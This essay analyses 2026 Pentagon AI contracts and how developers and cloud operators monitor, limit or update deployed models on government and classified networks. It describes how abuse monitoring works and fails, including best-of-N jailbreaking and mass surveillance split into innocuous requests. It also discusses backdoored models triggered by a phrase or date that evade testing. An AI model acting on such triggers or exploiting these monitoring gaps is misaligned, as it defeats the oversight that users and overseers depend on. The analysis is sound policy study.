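OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on the day of Anthropic's deadline. It published extracts the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added to them on 2 March. OpenAI lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens. It also argues that the agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It bases this partly on running its own safety stack, having security-cleared staff involved and supplying its models only through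 the cloud.

The red lines as OpenAI announces them are unconditional. The contract language is full of conditions.

The published text begins by letting the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The protocols could in principle add to what the law requires, but the text does not identify them or who writes them.

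The Pentagon may not use the system to "independently direct" autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The contract also cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, which requires rigorous testing before deployment. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and senior officials must review certain weapons before the military develops or fields them. The contract's restriction on directing weapons has no effect where no rule requires human control. Similarly, its limit on high-stakes decisions covers only decisions that already need a human's approval.

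On surveillance, the February text ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". Almost any legal procedure could count as a constraint, and records that a data broker sells to anyone who pays are arguably no longer private. The wording therefore left open the practice that worried Anthropic most.

Within days, OpenAI and the Pentagon tried to close that gap with an amendment. It bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. It also records the department's understanding that this rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The parties had not yet signed it on 3 March, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026).

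OpenAI says the Pentagon "affirmed" that the deal excludes the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, and says that serving them would require a new agreement. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "a follow-on modification" to the existing contract, which sounds easier to get. Neither of the published clauses contains the exclusion. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept that he did not believe the exclusion was in the contract, because it would keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent intelligence work such as that for the war with Iran.

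### Do OpenAI's terms forbid more than the law?

The sentence about commercially acquired data is the best evidence that the terms restrict the government more than the law does. If Amodei is right that the government may lawfully buy Americans' location and browsing records, then a promise not to track Americans with them rules out something the law allows. The parties wrote the sentence in response to this criticism, and they would have had little reason to do so if it forbade only what was already illegal.

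Contract limits that merely repeat the law can also have some use. They oblige the Pentagon to OpenAI as well as to the public, so a breach gives the company grounds to end the agreement. It helps to have a second party with an interest in the rules because surveillance programmes are secret and rarely come before a court.

However, the amendment opens with "Consistent with applicable laws". The government could read the limitation narrowly, as only restating its existing duties, and argue that buying data it may legally buy is therefore not a breach. OpenAI's explanation for accepting the deal supports this argument somewhat. OpenAI says that the Pentagon "considers mass domestic surveillance illegal" and that the contract makes this explicit.

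The word "intentionally" narrows the protection further. American surveillance law has long distinguished between targeting someone and collecting their messages while targeting someone else, so the word has an ordinary legal use. But it excludes the case Anthropic had raised, in which a model gathers more about Americans than its user meant it to. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that the caveats about intent were worryingly unclear and offered a way out. The protection also covers only "U.S. persons and nationals", which includes citizens and permanent residents but generally not foreign students or tourists in the United States.

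The weapons clause is weaker. I can find no use of a weapon that it forbids and that current law and policy allow.

 The published wording simply tracks those rules, and the Pentagon writes many of them itself.

OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so a later, looser law would not loosen the contract. The published extracts only partly support this. They give a date for just one document, the weapons directive of 25 January 2023. They cite the surveillance statutes and Executive Order 12333, the presidential order on intelligence collection, without dates, and a president can rewrite an executive order without Congress. The phrases that set most of the limits, "applicable law" and "Department policy requires", are also undated and would ordinarily mean the law and policy in force when somebody uses the system. Even the dated reference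 is in the sentence about testing, not the one about human control.

On the published text alone, it is doubtful that the agreement freezes the rules on surveillance, and more doubtful that it freezes those on weapons. OpenAI could reply that a named statute means the statute as it stood when the parties signed, and that the company's public explanation shows what they intended. An unpublished clause might also settle the point.

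### What the released papers add

The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. It obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, and described them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Most of the pages concern the prototype agreements of July 2025. Only OpenAI's documents include a contract for classified networks, dated 27 February. The government redacted all the text under that contract's "System Oversight" heading.

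The Intercept found no such section in the papers from Google and xAI. This is weak evidence that those companies have no oversight terms, because the government had not yet released their classified agreements.

The most contested passage, in an earlier version of OpenAI's contract, describes "OpenAI Mission Models", which are built for national security work and "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document shows both parties agreeing to that version on 6 February. OpenAI told The Intercept that the passage came from a draft by the department, that the company had rejected the language, and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the released document was the final contract, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and later said it was not the final version. The Pentagon then said that no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase.

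Both parties' denials are specific and may well be true, but OpenAI confirmed in its explanation that the Pentagon asked for such models. The February contract still has the heading under which the phrase appeared, but the text beneath it is redacted, so outsiders cannot check what replaced the phrase.

### Google, xAI and the cloud companies

Google reached its agreement with the Pentagon for classified work in late April 2026. Axios's *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that a source confirmed the agreement covers "all lawful use". The contract is classified, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, and almost everything else known about its wording comes from a report by The Information, a technology news site.

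According to the text quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, the parties agree that Google's system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". This goes further than OpenAI's clause in one respect, because it mentions target selection and does not depend on another rule requiring human control. But contract drafters normally write "shall not" to create a duty, and "should not" reads more like advice. The sentence could also mean that mass surveillance is acceptable with appropriate human oversight, and nothing reported so far defines "appropriate".

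The same contract reportedly denies Google any right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". That may overstate the effect of the veto clause, which covers lawful decisions, so Google could still argue that an unlawful use breaks the agreement. Other developers also disclaim a say over operations. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and Altman told OpenAI's staff "You don't get to weigh in on that" when discussing strikes on Iran and the operation in Venezuela, according to a CNBC report quoted in Techdirt's *Anthropic stories*.

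9to5Google reported a more unusual term, which obliges Google to "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request". OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack. If both accounts are right, OpenAI can refuse to loosen a filter that hinders the military, while Google has promised to help. The government has a fair reason to want this help, because models can refuse requests by mistake, as Claude did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But the reported wording does not limit the government's requests to correcting such mistakes.

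Google's public statement commits the company to a "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight", but does not claim that the contract enforces that consensus.

Less information is available about xAI. In February a source told Axios that the company had accepted "all lawful use" at any classification level, and xAI did not respond to requests for comment. No limits on surveillance or weapons in its classified agreement are publicly known.

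Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia accepted terms similar to Google's, according to Fortune (2026). The terms may have only the any-lawful-use clause in common. A promise to adjust safety filters would mean something different for Amazon, which mainly hosts other companies' models, than for Google, which trains its own.

| Company | Permission | Wording on surveillance and weapons | Company's say over use | State of the text |
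|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the break | Foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and other uses its policy allowed | Bans mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Could grant exceptions, by Michael's account on request in real time | Military policy unpublished; described in court declarations |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Bars intentional domestic surveillance; bars independent direction of weapons where existing rules require human control | Keeps discretion over its safety stack, by its own account | Extracts published by OpenAI; released contract heavily redacted |
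| Google | All lawful uses | "Should not be used" for either without appropriate human oversight | No veto over lawful decisions; must help adjust filters on request | Classified; reported from an anonymous source |
| xAI | All lawful uses, at any classification level | None known | Not public | Only reported |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia | Reported as similar to Google's | Not public | Not public | Only reported |

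### Civilian agencies

GSA, the government's central purchasing agency, came close to imposing a stricter version of the Pentagon's rule. On 6 March 2026, a week after the break with Anthropic, it circulated a draft contract clause that gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". Under the draft, a system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2026). Such policies include any usage policy that goes beyond the law. The draft qualified this rule, but the firm still expected the rule to limit the filters and other guardrails that suppliers apply when a model answers.

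Contractors objected, and GSA published a much milder version on 17 June. The law firm Venable set out the changes in *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). The licence was still irrevocable for the length of the work, but GSA had "strictly limited" it to the purposes and scope defined in the contract or order. It covered only the model's commercially available features, "unless specified otherwise". A civilian agency buying on those terms would get roughly the product that other customers get, although the exception meant it could still write broader rights into a particular order. Venable also warned developers that the licence automatically extended to the government's contractors.

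The June draft would also require suppliers to disclose which models they used, report incidents affecting government data within 72 hours, give 30 days' notice of planned material changes, and tell the government if anyone had modified a model to comply with another country's rules. It would bar suppliers from training models on government data, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. A separate requirement that models be neutral and nonpartisan forbids developers to deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers. GSA did not define every term, and a developer and an agency could disagree about whether a refusal on ethical grounds is an ideological judgement.

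GSA issued the clause on 1 October as a "deviation", a change to its buying rules that contracting officers can use before formal rulemaking finishes (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). The clause took effect on 19 October with some of the changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, 2026). The licence had already changed greatly between March and June, so a developer or agency needs to check the October wording, and then the individual order, before assuming that the narrower version applies.

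## What can the developer and the cloud operator see?

A developer can enforce its terms only if it learns of breaches, and detecting and acting on them normally takes several steps. Software scores a prompt and the model's answer for signs of misuse. A system stores a copy and flags exchanges that look suspicious, either alone or as part of a pattern. A person reads the flagged exchanges that software cannot settle. Then somebody warns the customer, blocks requests or closes the account. A missing step weakens all the later ones. For example, a person cannot review a prompt that was not stored.

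Commercial cloud operators can do all of this, although the developer may see nothing. In government clouds, the agency does more of the work. For classified networks, public evidence establishes little beyond the scoring.

### Commercial clouds

On Azure, Microsoft's commercial cloud, classifiers score each prompt and answer in real time for harmful text or images, and a filter blocks anything above a set threshold. A second system scores customers on patterns across their traffic. According to Microsoft, the score depends on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks deliberate. A customer who keeps trying to jailbreak a model (trick it into dropping its safeguards) is likely to get a high score.

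Microsoft then samples suspicious exchanges for review. By default, another AI model reviews them and keeps no copy. If that model's confidence is low, an authorised Microsoft employee may read the exchange on a secured workstation, with a manager's approval for each access. When reviewers confirm abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Microsoft can withdraw the customer's access if the abuse is severe or repeated.

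Microsoft states that prompts and answers are not available to OpenAI or the other developers whose models it sells this way, and that the models do not interact with the developers' own services. Letting another company host a model can therefore prevent its developer from seeing how people use it, even without an air gap.

Customers who cannot let Microsoft's employees read their data can apply for "modified abuse monitoring", which ends human review and the storage of data for it. Microsoft accepts applications only from customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme, and may apply stricter criteria for some advanced models. Software can still review each exchange as it happens, and Microsoft can restrict an account if the software detects severe or recurring abuse. Microsoft may also ask the customer to turn human review back on, and acknowledges that detection may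 be less accurate without human review. Customers need separate approval to switch off the content filters.

Amazon's rules for Bedrock, its service for accessing models from many developers, depend on the model. AWS staff generally cannot see the traffic, but AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists the exceptions. For OpenAI's models, apart from the open-weight ones, AWS keeps exchanges for up to 30 days if a classifier flags them, so that software can analyse them. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, two of Anthropic's most capable models, it keeps all exchanges for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may read the flagged ones. If AWS suspects a violation, it may ask the customer to explain, and it can suspend a customer who does not reply.

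To use Fable 5, customers must first switch on a setting that lets AWS keep and review the data, or Bedrock will reject the request. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS reviews exchanges only where the model's developer requires human review as a condition of access, and the developer does not receive the data. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 have no such condition, and AWS does not keep their traffic, whatever the customer's setting.

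Under the first version of this arrangement, when Fable 5 briefly went on sale in June 2026, customers gave AWS permission to pass their data to Anthropic through a setting called "provider_data_share", according to InfoQ (2026). AWS now describes that setting as a legacy option and says that AWS shares no content with developers. But Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that Anthropic itself handles the stored data of customers who buy Claude Platform on AWS, a separate product. Which company can read a customer's prompts could therefore depend on which product the customer buys through AWS, even if the model is the same.

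Anthropic wants 30 days of data because some misuse does not show up in a single exchange. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will get through, and each attempt may look like a clumsy question. An espionage campaign can spread its work over many sessions and accounts. A classifier that discards each exchange after scoring it cannot compare it with others. Where Anthropic holds the data, its staff cannot read it by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged conversations, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

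### Government clouds

As of June 2026, Azure Government keeps the automated content filter on by default. But Microsoft does not enable every abuse monitoring feature there, and does not specify which are missing. It makes the customer responsible for "reasonable technical and operational measures" to detect misuse.

Microsoft stated in its July 2025 documentation that none of the OpenAI features it had enabled in Azure Government stored customer data at rest. Human review on the commercial service relies on a store of flagged prompts, so presumably no Microsoft employee was reading Azure Government prompts at that time. The 2026 documentation does not repeat the statement, and the arrangement may have changed since.

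Amazon documents less. In September 2026, AWS's published list of how Bedrock differs in GovCloud covered model availability and security approvals but not abuse detection or human review. The simplest reading is that the commercial rules apply unchanged, including review by AWS staff for any model that requires it. But AWS says in an undated post on its public sector blog that it does not use or store the AI content that Bedrock processes in GovCloud. The post may be older than the 2026 retention rules. If AWS offers a model such as Fable 5 in GovCloud on the usual terms, the post is wrong about that model. An agency would have to ask AWS who can read its prompts.

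Commercial customers can also be made responsible for detection. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a scheme for commercial customers, such as banks, that cannot accept outside reviewers. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated monitoring of data that can stay in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. The software looks for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials and attempts to develop biological weapons or cyberattacks. It sends flags directly to the customer, whose own staff review them.

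This works well when the customer wants to catch the culprit, as a bank does when someone uses a stolen password, but badly when an agency's leadership has ordered something the developer forbids. The staff reading the flags might object or report it internally, but the developer would not know unless somebody told it.

### Classified clouds and Claude Gov

Microsoft has described the models in its classified regions in more detail than their safeguards. *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government Secret and Top Secret* (2026) describes what the model can do for national security customers in Microsoft's air-gapped clouds, but does not describe any abuse monitoring. It lists improved observability (the ability to tell from logs and measurements what a system is doing) and improved safety guardrails as future work. Some guardrails therefore presumably existed in January 2026,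 but the announcement does not show whether anyone stored or read prompts. The rules may be in contracts or classified documents.

Far more is known about Claude Gov because of the lawsuit. The commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only its risk-scoring monitor. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that this monitor can record scores but can't block anything. Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts.

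An agency or integrator with access to the scores could still look for users with unusually high ones and open their logs. The court's order does not specify who, if anyone, can read the scores, or what counts as risky. A score for chemical weapons risk, for instance, would be of little help in finding mass surveillance.

Like the rest of the court's technical account, these findings are based on declarations from Anthropic's side that the government did not rebut. Anthropic had a strong interest in denying that it had access. But the Pentagon and its contractors run the networks, so they were better placed than anyone to show that it did. They offered no such evidence, though it would have helped their case a great deal.

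### How much could Anthropic see?

In February 2026, before the dispute reached court, Axios described Anthropic as claiming enough visibility into Pentagon operations to be comfortable with every use of its model. One person familiar with the dispute was sceptical of that claim. Another told Axios that Anthropic did have visibility and was confident that the Pentagon was following its policies. By April, Axios reported, Anthropic was telling the federal appeals court in Washington that it had no visibility into a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

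The two accounts are consistent if the February sources meant second-hand knowledge. The California court found that Anthropic lacks "direct visibility", which doesn't rule out hearing about Claude's use from others. Palantir knows which of its products call Claude and roughly what for, and the Pentagon sends Anthropic feedback about its models. Under Secretary Emil Michael complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software contractor, had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Anthropic denies raising concerns about the operation. If Michael is right, people at the company could at least hear that Claude had been involved in a particular operation and ask about it.

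That kind of knowledge cannot justify being comfortable with every use. A contractor can report that analysts use Claude to summarise intercepted messages without knowing whose messages a particular analyst entered. If the second source described it correctly, Anthropic's confidence must have depended heavily on trust in its partners and the Pentagon.

Each account also suited Anthropic at the time. In February it needed to show that its red lines had some effect on a network it could not enter, and after the designation it needed to show that it could not tamper with Claude there. The court declarations deserve more weight because they are specific and sworn, while the February sources were anonymous and neither was reported to have explained how Anthropic could see anything.

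### OpenAI's claim to verify its red lines

OpenAI claims that its deployment under the February agreement "will enable us to independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, partly by "running and updating classifiers". It also promises to send engineers with security clearances to help the government, and to keep cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". It contrasts this with the approach of other developers, which it says have reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. That fairly describes Claude Gov's monitoring, though Anthropic also trained the model to behave safely. If OpenAI's classifiers can block a request and its own staff can read what the classifiers flag, OpenAI has two powers that Anthropic lacked.

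Running classifiers on a classified network is feasible, but updates would have to go through the same controlled transfer as other software. OpenAI therefore could not respond to a new way of evading them within hours, as it might on the open internet. OpenAI stresses that the deployment is "cloud-only", which keeps the models off drones and other devices in the field. But a cloud-only deployment can still be air-gapped, so this restriction does not let OpenAI see usage from outside the network.

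Independent verification would require OpenAI's own employees to see the flags and enough of the surrounding exchange to judge them. They would also need a way to tell colleagues what they had found without revealing secrets. OpenAI has not said who reads the flags, whether anyone stores the prompts behind them, or what a researcher "in the loop" is allowed to open. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* describes the cleared employees as checking in on the systems, which could mean reviewing suspicious prompts or just keeping the software running. OpenAI says the promised researchers will "help improve systems over time", which they could do with test prompts alone.

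The contract's "System Oversight" terms may cover some of what the developer and the cloud operator can see, but they are redacted in the copy released to The Intercept. OpenAI's access also depends on who operates the cloud. If the models run through a Microsoft service built like the commercial one, OpenAI would see no prompts unless the parties had agreed otherwise.

There is also pressure not to block prompts. The Pentagon's request for models that rarely refuse, which The Intercept uncovered, would achieve little if a classifier kept blocking its prompts. Even with full control of its safety stack, OpenAI could set its classifiers to record prompts rather than block them, to avoid interrupting an operation by mistake. That would leave OpenAI closer to Anthropic's position, unless its staff could read the records.

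### One prompt in four settings

Suppose an analyst gives a model 5,000 location records from mobile phones and asks it to sort them by each phone's overnight location. The table shows what happens to that prompt in a commercial cloud, a government cloud and two classified deployments. The Claude Gov column describes the arrangement before the Pentagon began removing Claude Gov.

| Step | Commercial Azure, standard monitoring | Azure Government | Claude Gov | OpenAI's classified deployment |
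|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored | Yes, in real time | Yes, by default | Yes; the monitor records a risk score | Yes, by OpenAI's account |
| Stored | Possibly, for human review if flagged | Not specified; no OpenAI features stored data at rest in July 2025 | The score, yes; the prompt, not public | Not public |
| Flagged | By content classifiers and pattern detection | Partly by Microsoft's filter; otherwise the customer's job | Not public | Presumably by OpenAI's classifiers |
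| Read by a person | In some cases, by authorised Microsoft staff | By whomever the customer assigns | Not by Anthropic; otherwise not public | Not public; OpenAI has cleared staff "in the loop" |
| Acted on | Filter can block; Microsoft can warn or suspend | Filter can block; customer must deal with other misuse | Monitor cannot block | OpenAI claims full control of its safety stack; blocking rules not public |
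| Visible to the developer | No prompts or answers | No access documented | No prompts or scores | Not public |
| Evidence | Microsoft | Microsoft | California court | OpenAI |

The prompt would probably pass without a flag even on commercial Azure, where monitoring is most complete. Microsoft's content classifiers detect harmful text and images, and a list of coordinates would not count as either. Someone would have to build a classifier to detect mass surveillance, and it would make mistakes.

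### The cost of false alarms

If the users of a classified network sent one million prompts a day and a classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the innocent ones, it would produce about 10,000 false flags a day. These figures are illustrative. Even the unclassified GenAI.mil portal averaged at most several hundred thousand prompts a day in its first five months, and classified networks presumably have fewer users. But at the same error rate, 50,000 prompts a day would still produce about 500 false flags.

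Only people with the right clearances may read flagged prompts. At two minutes each, reviewing 10,000 of them would take about 333 hours, or a full working day for about 42 people. Some prompts will also contain material from programmes that only a handful of officials may know about, so an ordinary top-secret clearance would not be enough to read them.

Reviewers would find no breach in most of what they read. If 100 prompts that day broke the terms and the classifier caught 90 of them, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. It is hard to keep reading carefully when so few flags are correct. The operator could raise the threshold to get fewer flags, but it would then miss more real breaches.

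A second model could check the first one's flags, as happens on commercial Azure. If it correctly dismissed 95 per cent of the false positives, about 500 a day would remain, which two people could read. The workload therefore does not rule out human review on a classified network, but a handful of cleared researchers would need good software to filter the flags first.

Software that good is harder to build for military work. Soldiers and intelligence analysts routinely ask about explosives, intercepted messages and the weak points of buildings, so a classifier designed for the public would flag them constantly. A developer would normally fix this by studying the false alarms and retraining the classifier. Anthropic could not do that for Claude Gov because it could not see the prompts or the scores. OpenAI's cleared staff might be able to if the Pentagon lets them look at real traffic, and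 this may be their most useful work.

### What a prompt does not reveal

A better classifier would still have trouble with the analyst's 5,000 location records, because the prompt might be identical for very different purposes. The analyst might be looking for earthquake survivors, or checking whether soldiers' own phones give away the position of a base. The same request could help to find the members of a foreign militia, which Anthropic's military policy allowed, or to identify everyone who attended a protest in Ohio.

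Coordinates in Ohio suggest that many of the phones belong to Americans, and a classifier could flag the data for that reason. But location does not establish nationality, since foreigners visit Ohio and Americans travel abroad. The records also don't show how the government got them. A court may have ordered a phone company to hand them over in a criminal investigation, or an agency may have bought them from a data broker. Under OpenAI's amended terms, much depends on these facts and on whether anyone is "intentionally" tracking Americans.

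Dario Amodei made the same argument against OpenAI's safety layer in a leaked memo to Anthropic's staff. He wrote that a model lacks information about whether the data it is analysing comes from Americans or foreigners, and whether a human is in the loop. The Decoder quotes his estimate that such safeguards are, for military purposes, "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". Amodei was writing about a rival that had just won the work his company was losing, and he gave no basis for the percentages. But his technical point is sound and applies equally to Claude Gov's risk scores.

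A model that ranks possible targets returns the same list whether an officer spends an hour checking it or a program passes it directly to a missile battery. A monitor that reads only prompts and answers cannot distinguish these cases, because they differ in what happens after the model answers. It might, however, detect requests arriving too fast for any person to be checking the results.

Both companies object to mass surveillance, but it is also hard to detect because a large programme can consist of thousands of small requests, each of which looks like an ordinary inquiry about one suspect. Integrators' software may split the work this way for purely technical reasons. A monitor would have to store and compare the requests to notice that together they cover a whole city. Anthropic gives this same reason for keeping its commercial customers' data for 30 days, but there is no public evidence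 that anyone stores and compares prompts in this way on a classified network.

Some of the missing information exists elsewhere. The integrator knows what its product does, and the agency should have a record of the legal authority for each investigation. Public bodies using Bedrock already have to consider purpose before they start. AWS advises those whose prompts are blocked to check whether the developer permits their intended use, since some restrictions on surveillance and policing are absolute and others allow exceptions. An agency could attach a case number and a stated purpose to every request, and a reviewer could then compare the two. This would catch an analyst who strayed from an approved task, but the reviewer would also need to see the case file to catch an agency that gave a false purpose.

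## Can the developer change, limit or switch off a model after delivery?

Once Claude was running on the Pentagon's classified networks, Anthropic could not switch it off or alter it. Anthropic still decided how to train the next version and whether to supply one, and the government eventually based its technical argument on that control over future versions.

### Four kinds of control

A developer that wants to limit a customer's use of a model could try to shut the model down, alter it, withhold the next version, or train limits into it before delivery. How well each option works depends on where the model runs.

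| Power | Hosted commercial service | Government cloud | Air-gapped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut the model down | Immediately on the developer's own service; otherwise through the cloud operator | Through the operator, if their contract allows it | No remote means; somebody inside has to do it |
| Alter it | Whoever hosts it can replace the model or adjust its filters at any time | The operator makes the change, within its security authorisation | Only by supplying a new model, which the customer tests first |
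| Withhold the next version | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the old version keeps running |
| Train limits in before delivery | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the customer can reject the model |

A developer can shut down a model on its own service by refusing requests. In a government cloud, the operator owns the servers, so the developer must ask the operator to act and needs a contract that entitles it to ask. On an air-gapped network, the developer can end the contract, which may put the customer in breach if it keeps using the model, but the model will keep working until someone inside the network stops it.

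Altering a model is more complicated, because its behaviour depends on more than its weights. The surrounding software usually adds standing instructions, known as a system prompt, to each request, and filters may check inputs and outputs. A company that hosts its own model can quickly change the weights, instructions and filters. Behind an air gap, the integrator or the agency can still edit the instructions and filters, so the system's behaviour can change even if the weights don't. The developer can change the weights there only if the customer agrees to install a new file.

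Withholding the next version does the customer no harm at first. The harm grows as other models improve, and it depends on whether the customer has another supplier. In early 2026 the Pentagon had no other frontier model on its classified networks, so a threat to withhold the next version would have put some pressure on it. (Foreign governments that depend on American suppliers have a similar worry.) But Anthropic did not make that threat. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that a developer might not be free to withhold a model the government considers essential.

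### The alleged kill switch

Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in his March 2026 memorandum that he feared Anthropic would sabotage an operation if it felt the military had crossed a red line. In a declaration on 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation.

Michael's main evidence of intent was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. He did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop that use. The government also did not dispute that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before the designation, that Anthropic did not object to the use.

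Anthropic answered with declarations from its chief science officer and Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. The California court accepted their account that Anthropic has no remote switch or login, that the model's weights are fixed, and that every new version undergoes outside testing. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the federal appeals court in Washington, adds that the company cannot operate any of the classifiers or monitoring tools attached to the running model.

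The point about weights also answers Michael's warning about "drift", meaning that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. A deployed copy takes in no new data from Anthropic. It can become less useful as the world changes, since a model trained before a new type of drone appears has no information about it unless a user supplies the details. But Anthropic could not speed up this decline or time it to spoil an operation.

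These witnesses work for Anthropic, but the government did not contradict them. It had begun auditing the Anthropic technology on its systems for malicious or unintended intrusions, but did not claim to have found any. It also relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing for one of its arguments. In a second declaration, a week after the first, Michael dropped the claim about interference during an operation and discussed only the risk from updates. Government lawyers later told the California court that real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern".

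That answers the question for Claude Gov, but not for every model on a classified network. Anthropic's brief limits its claim to "existing arrangements", and a different contract could give a developer more access. If OpenAI runs and updates its own safety stack for the Pentagon, as it says, it may have more power over a deployed model than Anthropic did. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's arrangement on the day it broke with Anthropic, so technical control is unlikely to have been its main objection to Anthropic, which, unlike OpenAI, had not agreed to "all lawful purposes".

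### The appeals court's question

On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Its *Order* (2026) also told both sides to address whether, and how, Anthropic can affect its models "before or after the models, or updates to them, are delivered". The judges had noted that the military relied on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude, and that Claude had built-in safeguards against uses Anthropic considers harmful.

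Two weeks later, Anthropic answered that it can influence a model "only prior to operational deployment", after which the government tests it. This ruled out a kill switch, but Anthropic also conceded that it can influence a model before deployment, and the government's better argument depends on that fact.

The argument is that an army will always need new versions of a model, because it cannot use the same one for years while its enemies' models improve. The developer controls the training that produces each new version, and nobody can work out from billions of weights what the model will do in every situation. According to a government filing in California, a developer that disapproves of some lawful operations could therefore "preemptively and surreptitiously" build its own "moral and policy judgments" into the next version. The government's lawyers called this model poisoning.

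A poisoned model could rank targets slightly worse or leave out the best option, and the commander might never learn that there had been a better answer. Training a model to be cautious about violence could have a similar effect by accident. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, stresses the uncertainty this creates for commanders. His *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) argues that the California court gave too little weight to what happens when the supplier of a mission-critical system reserves control over lawful military uses.

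The D.C. Circuit's majority found the argument persuasive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the September opinion, in which the judges reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version and that the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". On their reading of the statute, the risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and they did not accuse the company of bad motives.

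The majority was right that the Pentagon depends on new versions. But the Pentagon can keep running the old version while it tests the new one, and can refuse the new one altogether. A developer can therefore use training to gradually influence what the military can do in the future, but not to interrupt current operations. The California court drew a similar distinction when it held that worries about future models were not urgent, because the Pentagon decides when to deploy them.

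The argument about new versions can explain why the government left Claude running for six more months during a war. That would have been reckless if Anthropic could sabotage Claude remotely, as the kill switch theory held, but if the danger lay only in future versions, the copies already tested were no more dangerous than before. The government's interest in Mythos is harder to explain with the argument about new versions, because Mythos was a new model trained by the same company.

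### What testing can catch

The tests that each new version of Claude has to pass should catch any large change, such as a refusal to discuss targets or far more mistakes with intercepted messages than the old version made. The testers can then keep the new version off the network. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer made a similar point at the oral argument in May, saying that the government can choose not to buy a model that does not meet its needs.

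Rare faults are much harder to find. Suppose a new version gives a harmful answer to one in 10,000 of the prompts the military would actually send, and testers try 5,000 representative prompts. Their chance of seeing at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000, or about 39 per cent. They would need about 30,000 prompts to raise that chance to 95 per cent. Yet on a network that handled 50,000 prompts a day, the fault would appear about five times a day.

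These figures depend on testers recognising harmful answers. Testers can easily spot a plainly false statement if they know the truth, but a mediocre plan is harder to spot because experts disagree about plans and a new model differs from the old one in thousands of harmless ways.

A developer that wanted to sabotage its model could also evade the test prompts. Developers can train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase, place or date appears in a prompt, and researchers have built such models experimentally. More test prompts would help only if one of them contained the trigger. But the developer would have to guess what will appear in prompts it can never see, on a network where it cannot check whether the sabotage has worked. It would also need its engineers to keep the secret, and being discovered would probably ruin the company.

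Testing therefore addresses much of the government's concern about open or clumsy changes, but only a little of its concern about a competent, patient saboteur. The California court was still right that the government had not made its case, because it offered no evidence that the existing tests would miss vulnerabilities introduced by Anthropic. The Pentagon also determines the quality of those tests, and Hegseth's wish to remove obstacles in testing is an odd priority given the department's fear of poisoned models.

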